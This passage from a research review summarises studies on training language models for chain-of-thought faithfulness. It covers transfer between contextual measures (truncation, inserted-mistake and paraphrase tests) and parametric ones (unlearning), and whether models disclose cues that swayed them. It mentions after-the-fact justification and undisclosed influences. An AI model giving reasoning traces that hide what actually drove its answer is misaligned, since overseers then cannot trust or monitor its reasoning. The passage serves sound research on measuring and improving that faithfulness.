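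### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings another

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests whether training on one measure of faithfulness improves the others. Contextual measures either alter the trace, as in the truncation and inserted-mistake tests, or compare which parts of the prompt influence the trace with which parts influence the answer. Parametric measures use the unlearning test, which makes the model forget a reasoning step. The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two question sets, using traces ranked by one measure at a time.

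| Trained on | Tested on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A contextual measure | A parametric measure | 40 of 48 |
| A parametric measure | A contextual measure | 47 of 55 |
| One way of altering the trace | Another way of altering the trace | 96 of 144 |

If training on one measure had no effect on another, about half of the comparisons would improve by chance. The transfer in the last row is therefore fairly weak, even though those measures look the most alike. For instance, training on inserted mistakes did not reliably help with paraphrasing. A model scores well on the mistake test if its answers change when someone corrupts the trace, and on the paraphrase test if they stay the same when someone rewords it. A model that became more sensitive to any edit would do better on the mistake test and worse on the paraphrase test. Merging models trained on different measures reduced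 the inconsistency somewhat.

The gains were also small. The best contextual target, replacing the trace with filler, raised the parametric score by 0.040 on one question set and 0.026 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. That was about 80% of the gain from training on the parametric measure itself, which therefore raised the score by only 0.05 or less. The researchers recommend parametric measures as the more reliable target, but the consistency of the improvements supports this better than their size does.

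*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the two kinds of gain to different changes in the traces. Training on contextual measures made the reasoning agree with the answer more often and reduced after-the-fact justification. Training on parametric measures made the traces include more of the relevant facts. Including more of these facts would probably also make a trace seem more plausible, whether or not it disclosed an outside influence.

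The study left out the hint test because the test's results depend heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. The study therefore can't show whether a model that relies more on its trace will also report a cue that swayed it. When REMUL's developers rewarded hint mentions directly, the model seemed to rely less on its trace. Getting a model to both use its written reasoning and disclose what influenced it will probably require training and testing for each separately.
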